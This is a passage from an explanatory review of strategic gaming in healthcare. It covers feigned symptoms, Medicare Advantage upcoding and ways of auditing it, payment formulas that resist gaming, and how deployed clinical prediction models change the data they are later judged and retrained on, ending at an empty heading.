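Researchers also disagree about failure rates in other conditions. An earlier review by McWhirter and colleagues found that many patient groups often failed the tests, and that people with functional disorders, whose symptoms are real but don't come from structural damage to the nervous system, did so no more than others. Roor and colleagues object that the review included patients with dementia, for whom the tests are unsuitable, and report a 33% failure rate among people with functional seizures. *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* (2026) reports average failure rates of 2% to 8% across its groups, with no significant difference between patients and controls. Its patients were study volunteers, while the 33% came from clinical assessments, where the result could affect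 a patient's care.

People who seek an ADHD diagnosis and don't receive one may have been honestly mistaken. In the study by Dong and colleagues, 237 of the 464 adults did not receive an ADHD diagnosis, and half of those 237 had no psychiatric disorder. Many had presumably come because they or a doctor sincerely suspected ADHD. A clinic that assumed everyone it didn't diagnose was faking would greatly overestimate how common faking is.

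### What checking deters and what it costs

When a pharmacy checks one feature, patients can still lie about others. After British pharmacies tightened their checks on weight, Which? got the drug from some of them by making a false claim about blood pressure. Zava, one of the pharmacies that supplied it, said it relied on the "integrity and honesty" of its patients and that false information breached its terms. Unless a pharmacy enforces such terms, they deter only people who would feel bad about breaking them.

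Live checks are harder to cheat. Since January 2026, a pharmacy fails its inspection if it supplies weight-loss drugs without independently verifying the customer's weight, height or BMI, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC inspection framework update adds guidance on supervision, websites and weight loss*. There are no published figures on how many ineligible people this has stopped. The service that Deanfield and colleagues studied required a home blood test as well as the supervised weigh-in, and 4,025 of the 16,121 people who passed its first screening (25%) never completed the blood test. Some may have feared being caught, but others may have disliked needles or found a quicker seller. A fall in applications could therefore mean that a check has deterred people trying to cheat or that it has put off people who qualify.

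People who qualify for a drug can struggle to prove it. The GPhC received complaints that pharmacies had rejected evidence from wheelchair users, including weights recorded on a hoist scale. Other pharmacies had asked customers for photographs in their underwear and wrongly said that the regulator required it. These customers had to bear an extra burden or go without treatment because other people might lie. A pharmacy that counts only the false applications it catches will miss this burden.

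The main risk of checking for feigned ADHD is casting suspicion on honest people. *Non-credible symptom report in the clinical evaluation of adult ADHD* reports that one index of exaggerated answers detects 24% of feigned cases and correctly clears 97% of genuine ones at its strictest cutoff, compared with 69% and 74% at its loosest. If 100 of 1,000 people were faking, the strictest cutoff would catch 24 of them and wrongly flag 27 honest people, while the loosest would catch 69 and wrongly flag 234. Asking the honest people more questions after a positive result would do them little harm, but refusing them treatment could leave many of them ill.

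Refusal may also send people to worse sellers. The Independent's *New Year weight-loss resolutions spark doctor warning over fake online jabs* reported that almost one in ten Britons would buy the injections through platforms such as Facebook and TikTok if they could not get a prescription. The poll behind the story supports a weaker claim. When Ipsos (2025) asked 2,161 adults which sources they would consider using without a prescription from their regular doctor, 5% chose social media. A pharmacy that refuses a customer keeps a good record, but the customer is not protected if they then buy an unlicensed product. Researchers would need to follow the people whom pharmacies turn away to learn whether stricter checks improve health.

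## Clinicians and insurers who change the record: evidence from payment data

There is an official yearly estimate of how much American insurers gain from the way they record diagnoses, but nobody knows how many people lie to online pharmacies. Insurers in Medicare Advantage send the government diagnosis codes for their enrollees, and the codes affect how much the government pays them. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, provides a comparison group because its doctors earn little by recording extra diagnoses.

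### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

The government pays an insurer a yearly amount for each enrollee, based on a risk score that sums a value for age and sex and a value for each recorded condition. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. His age and sex were worth $6,726, diabetes added $1,284, and vascular disease would have added $3,620. Unlike an access rule, this formula has no cutoff, so an insurer can gain by adding a condition whether the enrollee is nearly healthy or already very ill.

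Upcoding means reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient has. Insurers can also search medical charts for real conditions that doctors failed to report. Like upcoding, this raises the payment without changing anyone's health, but it makes the record more accurate.

Insurers use part of the extra money to attract customers. In an illustration by MedPAC, three insurers cover identical people at the same cost. The first has a middling quality rating and $15 a month per enrollee to spend on extra benefits. The second has the top rating and $49. The third has the same rating as the first but codes more diagnoses, which raises its risk score by about 6% and gives it $52. It therefore gains slightly more from coding than the second insurer does from quality.

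### The official estimate

MedPAC expects the government to spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage enrollees in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. It attributes $22 billion of this to coding. Most of the rest arises because the programme attracts people who cost less than their risk scores predict, which would happen even if every code were correct.

To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC compares the risk scores of people in the two programmes who are alike in age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution. It assumes such people are equally ill on average and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. The gap was about 14% in 2024, and MedPAC projects that a change in the payment formula will reduce it to 10% in 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, cuts every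 Medicare Advantage score by 5.9%, the minimum the law allows. That leaves scores about 4% too high, which produces the $22 billion.

Part of the $22 billion gap exists because doctors in traditional Medicare leave out real diagnoses, so the figure is not an estimate of fraud. Measurements that don't depend on billing codes help to check the assumption that patients in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare are equally ill. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues, who used medical records and laboratory results and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage. But in the payment data, insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes really was more common among Medicare Advantage enrollees.

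Insurers dispute the size of the gap. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put the gap at only 1.5–2%. But three recent academic studies that MedPAC reviewed, covering years between 2014 and 2021, estimated a slightly larger gap than MedPAC did.

Insurers also differ widely from the average. Among the ten largest in 2024, risk scores ranged from about 8% below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. A uniform cut therefore takes money from insurers that code modestly and leaves aggressive ones with a profit. About half of all insurers, covering 16% of enrollees, lost more from the cut than they gained from coding. Honest patients are in a similar position when a service raises its cutoff because it expects everyone to exaggerate.

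### Which insurers are gaming?

Auditors can't decide which insurers to investigate from high diagnosis rates alone, because some insurers cover sicker people. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) notes that no labelled data on upcoding exist, so researchers can't train a model on known cases either.

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, show how much an auditor could still learn. In their model, a share $d_p^*$ of insurer $p$'s enrollees truly have a condition, and the insurer chooses what share $d$ to report:

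$$\Delta_p(d_p^*) = \arg\max_{d}\,[\,R(d) - \lambda_p\, c(d - d_p^*)\,].$$

$R$ is the payment, $c$ is the cost of inflating the rate, and $\lambda_p$ measures the insurer's reluctance to inflate it. The auditor sees only the reported rate. A reported rate of 10% could mean that 10% of enrollees have the condition and the insurer is honest, or that 5% have it and the insurer has doubled the figure. The data therefore set a minimum for $\lambda_p$ but no maximum.

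Ranking insurers by that minimum can put them in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues give an example with $R(d) = d$ and $c$ equal to the square of the inflation, so each insurer adds $1/(2\lambda_p)$ to the true rate. The last row of the table extends their example by swapping the two insurers' enrollees.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to game, $\lambda_p$ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate among its enrollees | 5% | 12% |
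| Rate it reports | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest $\lambda_p$ consistent with that report | 5 | 3.66 |
| Rate it would report for the other's enrollees | 17% | 6.7% |

Insurer 1 is more willing to game than Insurer 2, but Insurer 2 has both the higher reported rate and the lower minimum. Swapping their enrollees shows which insurer is more willing, because Insurer 1 would report more illness than Insurer 2 in either group.

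Nobody can observe the swap, but the question has the same form as asking how a different treatment would have affected a patient. Here the treatment is the choice of insurer, and the outcome is whether the enrollee receives the diagnosis. Chang and colleagues prove that the sign of this causal effect gives the correct order for any two insurers, even though neither one's $\lambda_p$ can be determined from the data. To estimate the effect, an auditor compares similar people covered by different insurers, which requires data on everything that affects both the choice of insurer and the diagnosis. The method also assumes that all remaining differences are due to gaming, so an insurer whose doctors were unusually good at finding real disease would rank as a gamer.

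Chang and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 20 insurers, in which all these assumptions held. When enrollees differed greatly between insurers, auditing the top seven insurers in the best causal ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual records. When enrollees differed most, ranking by reported rates did worse than choosing at random. When they didn't differ at all, the causal method did no better than the search for unusual records.

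The test on real data is much weaker. Private insurers' claims are not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and treated each US state as an insurer. They ranked the states by how readily doctors diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes, then compared the ranking with 104 state statistics. The strongest positive correlation was with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that were for-profit (0.29, p = 0.036). The next four correlations were not statistically significant, although three also concerned for-profit providers. With 104 comparisons, about five would reach p < 0.05 by chance. Uncomplicated diabetes was also an odd choice for finding upcoders, since MedPAC found that Medicare Advantage insurers report it less often than traditional Medicare does and report diabetes with complications far more often.

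Zapzalka and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Chang's, later used traditional Medicare as an example of a programme with no incentive to misreport diagnoses. Their method estimates what share of an insurer's reported diagnoses are false by checking whether the diagnosis has its usual consequences. For example, if diabetes raises the chance of a later complication by 20 percentage points in traditional Medicare, but by only 15 points among the people an insurer reports as diabetic, compared with similar people without the diagnosis, then a quarter of the insurer's reports are probably false. This assumes that diabetes is equally harmful in both programmes. If an insurer searched hard for real but mild cases, the difference would also be smaller, and the method would count some of those cases as false.

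### Dropping the diagnoses that are easiest to game

CMS has tried to make upcoding less profitable by changing the formula. In 2024 it began to phase in a version that no longer pays for some diagnoses, including angina and a form of malnutrition. The new version also gives diabetes the same value with or without complications, so an insurer gains nothing by reporting a more serious form. MedPAC estimates that the gap in 2024 would have been 18% under the old formula and 9% if CMS had applied the new one in full. Insurers may offset some of this reduction as they learn which codes now raise their payments. After an earlier revision that also removed diagnoses, MedPAC saw coding grow faster than usual between 2014 and 2015.

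Removing the diagnoses that insurers inflate most seems an obvious remedy, but Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, show that it can make a payment formula less accurate. Consider a single diagnosis, measured in standardised units, whose correct weight in the formula is 1. If the government gives it a weight of $\theta$, insurers inflate it by $k\theta$, where $k$ is larger for diagnoses that are easier to inflate. Each unit of inflation earns them $\theta$, so the overpayment is $k\theta^2$. The formula's extra squared error is

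$$(1-\theta)^2 + (k\theta^2)^2.$$

The first term is the error from giving a real illness too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. With $k = 1.5$, the extra error is 2.25 at full weight, 1 if the government drops the diagnosis, and 0.39 at half weight. Halving the weight halves both the inflation and the payment for each unit of inflation, so the overpayment falls by three-quarters, while the formula still uses much of the information in the diagnosis.

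If the government knew $k$ exactly, it could do even better by keeping the full weight and subtracting 1.5 from every payment. But if $k$ could be anything from 0.5 to 2.5, subtracting 1.5 could leave an error as large as 1, while halving the weight would leave an error of at most 0.64. This matters for Medicare Advantage because insurers differ so much in how heavily they code.

Dropping a diagnosis makes more sense when another feature that is harder to inflate carries nearly the same information. In another of Kaur and colleagues' examples, an easily inflated feature has a 0.98 correlation with a safer one. Using only the safer feature gives a worst-case extra error of 0.17, compared with 0.24 for a formula that keeps both and shrinks their weights. Dropping features can also help when some are much easier to inflate than others, because ridge regression, the standard method for shrinking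 weights, penalises all features equally.

Kaur and colleagues then simulated a payment formula for 5,000 Medicare beneficiaries. They based the patients' true conditions on a survey in which nobody had a reason to upcode, and inflated some of them to match published differences in Medicare Advantage coding. Of the formula's 115 conditions, 30 occurred in the data. A formula that kept 25 of these and shrank their weights had about 40% less squared error after gaming than one that kept and shrank all 30. It also did better than dropping the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to heavy coding. Six of those groups occurred in the data, and the 25-condition formula kept them all. The best formula kept 20 conditions, including some of the six groups, but was hardly more accurate than the one with 25.

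The 40% comes from a simulation in which insurers behaved exactly as the model assumes and the researchers generated the costs of care from CMS's own published weights, so it is not a forecast of savings. The researchers also measured how accurately the formula predicted each person's costs, while MedPAC estimated average overpayment. CMS's changes could reduce overpayment and still leave individual payments less accurate than they might be. Its equal weights for diabetes are closer to what Kaur and colleagues recommend than its removal of angina, because they keep a useful diagnosis in the formula while reducing the reward for exaggerating it.

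Andriola, Ellis and colleagues (2024) judge exclusion more favourably in *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas*. They asked clinicians to score groups of diagnoses from 0 to 5 for how vague or easy to game they were, then built formulas using data on 35 million commercially insured Americans under 65.

| Diagnoses in the formula | Share of variation in spending explained |
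|---|---|
| All scores | 53.9% |
| Scores of 4 and 5 excluded | 53.5% |
| Every group that raised any concern excluded | 46.9% |

Excluding the worst 12% of groups barely reduced accuracy, perhaps because the remaining diagnoses contained much of the same information. Excluding the 48% that raised any concern reduced it substantially. The first row already leaves out two chapters of the diagnosis manual, on external causes of illness and on factors that influence health. Adding them to the formula in the second row raised its figure to 56.8%, so avoiding doubtful codes reduced accuracy by more than the first two rows suggest. Andriola and colleagues measured accuracy only on existing records and did not test how insurers would respond to the new formula, which is the main question in Kaur and colleagues' simulation.

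CMS will next restrict which sources of diagnoses count towards risk scores. Under its *CY 2027 Rate Announcement*, diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews will stop counting from 2027, except for people who have switched insurer. An unlinked review adds a diagnosis without connecting it to a particular medical visit (CMS fact sheet, 2026). Insurers will still be able to report heart disease, for example, but they will have to link it to a visit. The change makes manipulation harder without removing the diagnosis from the formula.

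### Choosing patients instead of codes

Hospitals that can choose whom to treat can improve their figures without altering any record. Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, study what happens when a regulator judges hospitals by the average outcome of the patients they treat. They cite a 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues, which found that publishing hospitals' death rates in New York led to much worse outcomes for severely ill patients.

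Suppose a hospital could operate on 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 98 would survive with surgery and 97 without, and on 100 severely ill patients, of whom 80 would survive with surgery and 50 without. If the regulator rewards the survival rate, the hospital does best by operating only on the mildly ill, which earns a score of 98% and saves one life. If the regulator rewards the average benefit per operation, the hospital operates only on the severely ill and saves 30. Wang and colleagues recommend rewarding the total benefit, which leads the hospital to operate on everybody and save 31.

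The regulator then has to estimate how patients would have fared without treatment. A hospital that knows more about its patients than the regulator does can exploit this by treating people who would have done well anyway and taking credit for their recovery. Wang and colleagues simulated this with data from a stroke trial of heparin added to aspirin. Rewarding total benefit worked perfectly when the regulator knew everything the hospital knew. When the regulator knew nothing about individual patients, the hospital's choices led to worse outcomes than giving nobody heparin, and outcomes were worse still when the regulator knew only patients' age and sex. Adjusting a quality measure for a few more characteristics therefore doesn't always improve it.

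### Doctors who bend the rules for a patient

Doctors sometimes misreport a patient's condition so that an insurer will pay for care. The best-known survey of this practice is Wynia's *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (2000), which covered 720 American doctors in 1998. In it, 39% said they had used at least one of three tactics in the past year, according to a report in Insurance Journal (2000) and a later magazine survey. According to Relias Media's *Study*, 28% had exaggerated a patient's condition to prevent an early discharge from hospital, 24% had changed a diagnosis and 10% had recorded symptoms the patient didn't have. Some doctors must have used more than one tactic, because these figures add up to more than 39%.

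California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS* reports that 37% of the doctors said patients had asked them, at least "sometimes", to deceive an insurer, and that 29% thought gaming the system was necessary to provide good care. Freeman and Rathore (1999) had already found that many doctors approved of deceiving an insurer to get treatment a patient medically needed.

A later Medical Economics survey, *managed care can lying be good medicine*, found that 32% of internists admitted to altering diagnoses, while only 10% of paediatricians said they had misled insurers. One respondent described a 45-minute call about a CT scan that ended when the insurer's clerk said that "headache" would get it approved. The clerk revealed the rule to someone trying to satisfy it, as do sellers who coach customers for weight-loss drugs.

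If the doctors were right about what their patients needed, their false reports corrected for mistakes in the insurers' rules. But doctors who admit to lying have a reason to describe it as necessary, and nobody checked the patients' records. The surveys are also about 20 years old or older, and they concern insurers' approval rules, not diagnostic models.

Doctors and patients can now use AI to write appeals when an insurer refuses to pay. This is gaming if the appeal invents a symptom, but not if it only presents true facts more persuasively. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often AI-written appeals misstate a patient's condition.

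### From insurers to patients

Insurers resemble the rational player in the standard model much more closely than patients do. They can study a published formula, see how it pays and adjust their coding the following year. They also spread the cost of learning the rule over many people, whereas a patient who studies a triage form for an hour might get one earlier appointment. According to MedPAC, the 20 most common conditions in Medicare Advantage are worth an average of about $3,400 a year each. An insurer with a million enrollees that adds one such condition to the records of 1% of them would earn about $34 million a year, enough to fund many chart reviews.

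An insurer also faces no physical harm from the diagnoses it reports, whereas a patient who overstates their weight to get semaglutide has to live with the drug's side effects.

Some lessons about designing rules also apply to triage. A triage service may do better to reduce the weight of a useful but easily faked symptom than to ignore the symptom. The service would need its own estimate of how readily patients fake each answer, because insurers' use of diagnosis codes doesn't show this.

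Ranking is harder to apply to patients, because Chang and colleagues' method needs many decisions by each insurer and most patients fill in a triage form only a few times. A health service could use it to compare clinics that code patients' symptoms, but not to identify individual patients who lie. Chang and colleagues warn that such rankings could lead to unfair accusations, particularly against people who can't easily defend themselves. They suggest that auditors first run the method alongside existing checks without acting on its results.

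## Estimating the effect of deploying a model

Auditors can compare insurers because different insurers cover similar people. A health service that uses the same triage model for all its patients cannot make this kind of comparison. It can observe what happened with the model in use, but the effect of deployment also depends on what would have happened without it.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, define the effect as a difference between two averages. If $Y$ is a bad outcome, such as death, and $\theta$ is the model, it is

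$$\tau(\theta) = E[\,Y \mid \text{do}(\text{use } \theta)\,] - E[\,Y \mid \text{do}(\text{use no model})\,],$$

where "do" means that somebody sets the condition, as in an experiment. If 3% of patients would die with the model in use and 4% without it, the deployment effect is −1 percentage point. Boeken and colleagues prove that records from only one of the two situations cannot reveal this difference without further assumptions, however many records there are.

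Comparing the model's accuracy before and after it goes live doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 40% of people with a high score went to hospital within a week before a service began to use the score, and only 20% do so now. The model seems to overestimate risk, but at least three causal paths lead to the same figures:

- A high score prompts a clinician to treat the patient sooner, and the treatment keeps the patient out of hospital.
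- Patients learn which answers produce a high score, and people who could have waited start to give them. Nobody's health improves.
- Clinicians who trust the score send patients to a different hospital, whose records the service doesn't receive. The recorded outcome changes but the real one does not.

The model has prevented half of the admissions on the first path and none on the other two. In practice, patients' reports, clinicians' treatment and the recorded outcome can all change at the same time.

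### Data that depend on the model

Computer scientists call the general problem performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed data distribution, whereas performative prediction treats the distribution as a function of the deployed model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Strategic classification is the special case in which people's best responses to the model determine the data.

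The usual remedy for a model that has become inaccurate is to retrain it on recent data. In the 1,000-applicant example, suppose the service eventually learns which applicants were ill, including those it refused, and accepts any score at which more than half of people are ill. If everyone answers honestly, it sets the cutoff at 6, where 67% are ill. Everybody with a true score of 4 or 5 then reports a 6, and the share of people with that score who are ill falls to 25%, so retraining raises the cutoff to 7. People with a true score of 5 or 6 respond by reporting a 7. Of the 225 people who now report that score, 110 (49%) are ill, so retraining raises the cutoff to 8.

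The process may stop there, since most people who report an 8 are ill. But nobody reports a 6 or 7 any more, so the latest data contain no evidence about those scores. A model that assumed a steady rise in risk between 5 and 8 would estimate that just over half of people with a 7 are ill. It would lower the cutoff to 7, and the cycle would start again.

A rule is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule back. Write $R(\theta', \mathcal{D}(\theta))$ for the average loss of rule $\theta'$ on the data that rule $\theta$ produces. A stable rule satisfies

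$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta'} R(\theta', \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})),$$

while the best rule has the lowest loss on its own data:

$$\theta_{\text{best}} = \arg\min_{\theta} R(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

These can differ, as they do in the example when the service maximises total benefit instead of minimising mistakes. Treatment again benefits an ill person by 10 units and harms a healthy person by 2. When everybody games a cutoff of 6, the people who report a 6 gain an average of 1 unit each from treatment, and everyone the service refuses is healthy. Retraining therefore leaves the cutoff at 6 and the total benefit at 1,600. Announcing a cutoff of 7 would raise the total to 1,760, but the service can't learn this from its current data because the gain appears only after people respond to the new rule.

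*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, restates a theorem of Perdomo and colleagues on when repeated retraining settles on a single stable rule. The loss must be smooth and curve upwards around its minimum, and the data must not react too strongly to the model. For example, suppose a clinic publishes a forecast of its patients' average symptom score, and each point in the forecast raises the actual average by $\varepsilon$. If the average would be 3 with a forecast of zero, retraining with squared error gives

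$$\theta_{t+1} = 3 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the forecasts go from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and approach 6. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they rise until they reach the top of the scale. The theorem gives no guarantee if any of its conditions fails. A count of mistakes fails the smoothness condition because the count jumps as the cutoff passes each person's score.

A model may accurately predict the data it influences and still be a bad one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

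### Models that spoil later data

Most medical work on this problem concerns clinicians, who change a patient's outcome by acting on a prediction. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. They trained a model to predict deaths. In later records, they changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the predictions, and then retrained the model on the altered records.

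One round of retraining cut the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly rated as low-risk, by 9% to 39%. The cutoff was always low enough to catch 90% of deaths. The largest fall, from 44% to 27%, appears in an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), although the model had prevented only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. That fall would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Average specificity over all rounds of retraining is probably a better guide, and it fell less, from 60% to 48%.

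Prevented deaths may not explain the whole loss. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to be low-risk, to represent neglect by staff whom the scores had reassured. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. With a specificity of 44%, the model catches 90 of them and correctly classifies 396 of the other 900 as low-risk. Preventing 5% of the 90 deaths changes four or five outcomes, and neglect changes about four. The neglected patients look healthy, so a retrained model might need a much lower cutoff to catch them.

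One model can also affect the training of another. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, before they trained a model to predict deaths. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of which followed a kidney injury. The kidney model prevented 18 of those 404 deaths when 5% of its correct warnings succeeded, and 185 when half did. The death model's specificity was 8% lower in the first case and 15% lower in the second. When two models ran at the same time, acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction outdated, which lowered effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

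Marking the patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, or leaving them out of the data, only partly repaired the retrained models. A hospital can do either only if it records when doctors act on predictions. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that the researchers advise developers to simulate their plans for updating a model at each site before using the model there.

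The model in these simulations loses accuracy partly because it saved lives, so the loss is not itself a harm to patients. But patients can be harmed when a hospital acts on the retrained model. In a simulated example by Boeken and colleagues, treatment prompted by a model reduced the share of people with a bad outcome from about a half to 1 in 33. A model retrained on those results rated the same people as low-risk, because treatment had protected them. Using the retrained model would have withdrawn the treatment and raised the share with a bad outcome by about 47 percentage points.

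### Models that harm patients and stay accurate

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine takes over from failing lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives people who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. They don't get ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Because none of them get ECMO, nobody learns whether better machines would have saved some of them.

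Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when deploying a model can harm patients without lowering its AUC. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. In their main example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

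In a hypothetical example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with it and 30 without. Before the change, the fast-growing group receives radiotherapy, 120 patients survive in total, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, that group no longer receives it and 100 patients survive, but the AUC rises to 0.70 because the difference in survival between the groups has grown.

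A rising AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on whom the service treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' results come to this:

| Earlier policy | Policy with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat those with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
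| Treat everyone | Treat those at highest risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those at highest risk | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds only in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and the same mix of patients before and after deployment. In the researchers' numerical experiments within that setting, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even though the treatment effects weren't extreme.

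Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, doesn't reliably show whether deploying a model helps patients either. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30% of a group of patients will have a heart attack, a hospital starts treating them because of this prediction, and 30% still have one. The model is as well calibrated as before, but the treatment didn't lower the group's risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that deploying any model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

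### Monitoring a model that changes care

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies how a hospital could detect a real decline in a model's performance despite these effects. The model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, and a clinician who sees the prediction decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. Suppose the model flags 100 patients as high-risk, 40 of them would return without follow-up, and follow-up prevents half of those returns. If clinicians book it for everyone, only 20 return, and the model's positive predictive value appears to halve. Counting only patients without follow-up doesn't fix this, because clinicians tend to skip it for those who seem safest.

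One correction gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their type. If patients of a given type have a 10% chance of going without follow-up, each one who does counts ten times. This relies on two of the assumptions needed to estimate a CATE from records: no unmeasured common causes, and some chance of each option for every type of patient. The second tends to fail as clinicians come to trust the model, since eventually no high-risk patient goes without follow-up. Randomising follow-up guarantees both, but some patients then miss an appointment their clinician would have booked.

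Feng and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations where patients' risk suddenly rose after the 500th patient. A monitor that ignored clinicians' responses raised the alarm fastest when everyone's risk rose, because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when clinicians began to use it, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the quickest checked whether the model's predictions had become too confident in any group of patients. Randomising follow-up sped up detection only when the change affected people who received follow-up. When the change affected people who did not, detection was faster under ordinary practice, which included more people without follow-up. Every simulation contained a real decline in the model's performance, so the comparison doesn't show how often the monitor that ignored clinicians' responses would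 raise a false alarm.

### When patients respond too

Boeken and colleagues assume that a model can change outcomes but not the features it receives, and van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that the mix of features stays the same. Both assumptions fail when patients change their answers. Feng and colleagues mention that a model may lead patients to join or leave a hospital, but they simulate only clinicians' decisions.

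Gaming can look like successful treatment. Suppose a model predicts that 67% of people with a symptom score of 6 will have a complication, and after deployment only 25% do. If the same kind of people still report a score of 6, treatment may have prevented most of the complications, but if three-quarters of those now reporting a 6 exaggerated milder symptoms, treatment may have prevented none. Gaming also lowers the AUC, so a service that once treated nobody and now treats high scorers could wrongly conclude from van Amsterdam and colleagues' table that its model was helping.

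Reweighting old records can't correct for this. The method counts each old record more or less heavily so that the mix of features matches the new data. In the 1,000-applicant example, 60 people originally reported a 6, and 240 do so once everyone in the manipulation band exaggerates, so each old record with a 6 counts four times. Since 40 of the original 60 were ill, reweighting gives an estimate of 160 ill people among the 240, when the true number is 60. Across all scores, it gives an estimate of 300 ill people, when the true number is 200. The method fails because the score now has a different meaning, as in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example, where a change of monitors altered the readings.

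Butler and colleagues explain the difference by where a shift enters the causal graph. If a disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms, a model of how it produces them still holds. If the shift changes how the disease produces a symptom, they conclude that the symptom can no longer be used to detect it. That conclusion is too strong for gaming, since a quarter of people who report a 6 are ill and nobody with a score below 4 is. But the service still needs new evidence of what a 6 now means. The same problem can arise without false reports. In another of their examples, wider screening for lung cancer finds some tumours before patients have lost much weight, which changes the relationship between weight loss and the disease.

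### Randomising the rollout

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of a model's safety. Researchers give the model to randomly chosen care teams or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those elsewhere. They can then estimate the effect of deployment directly, including how patients and clinicians respond, without modelling that behaviour. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because other policies and people's health may also change over the same period.

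Randomising whole clinics rather than individual patients is especially important if patients adapt. Neighbours can tell each other what to write on a form, and one person's earlier appointment may be another's delay. The price is a larger trial. If each of $K$ clinics has $m$ patients, and $r$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same clinic, the trial gives about as much information as

$$\frac{Km}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

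independent patients. With 20 clinics, 500 patients in each and a correlation of only 0.02, 10,000 patients are worth about 900.

The assumption most likely to fail is that clinics don't affect one another. Patients turned away because of the model may go to a nearby comparison clinic, making it busier and its results worse, so the model would look better than it is. A trial can also end too soon. If patients take six months to learn which answers get them the result they want, a three-month trial estimates the model's effect before they start gaming it. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a trial can take years, by which time the model may need updating and testing again.

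In a staggered rollout, clinics get the model in random order, and researchers compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. A health service may accept this design more easily because every clinic eventually gets the model. Researchers have to separate the model's effect from other changes over time, and allow that effect to change as clinics keep using the model. Suppose a model at first prevents four admissions a month at each clinic, but causes two extra a month once patients have learned to game it. A study that assumes a constant effect might report a benefit just because most of its clinics had used the model only briefly.

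Boeken and colleagues suggest an alternative when a trial is impossible. A doctor states their intended treatment before seeing the prediction and their final decision afterwards. Suppose doctors would treat 30% of a group of similar patients without the prediction and 60% with it, and that 10% of treated patients die compared with 20% of untreated ones. The expected death rate is then 17% without the model and 14% with it, so the deployment effect is −3 percentage points. The method assumes that the model affects health only by changing the treatment, and that the records include every common cause of treatment and death. It also doesn't capture gaming, because hiding the prediction from the doctor doesn't restore the answers patients would have given if no model existed.

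### Varying the cutoff

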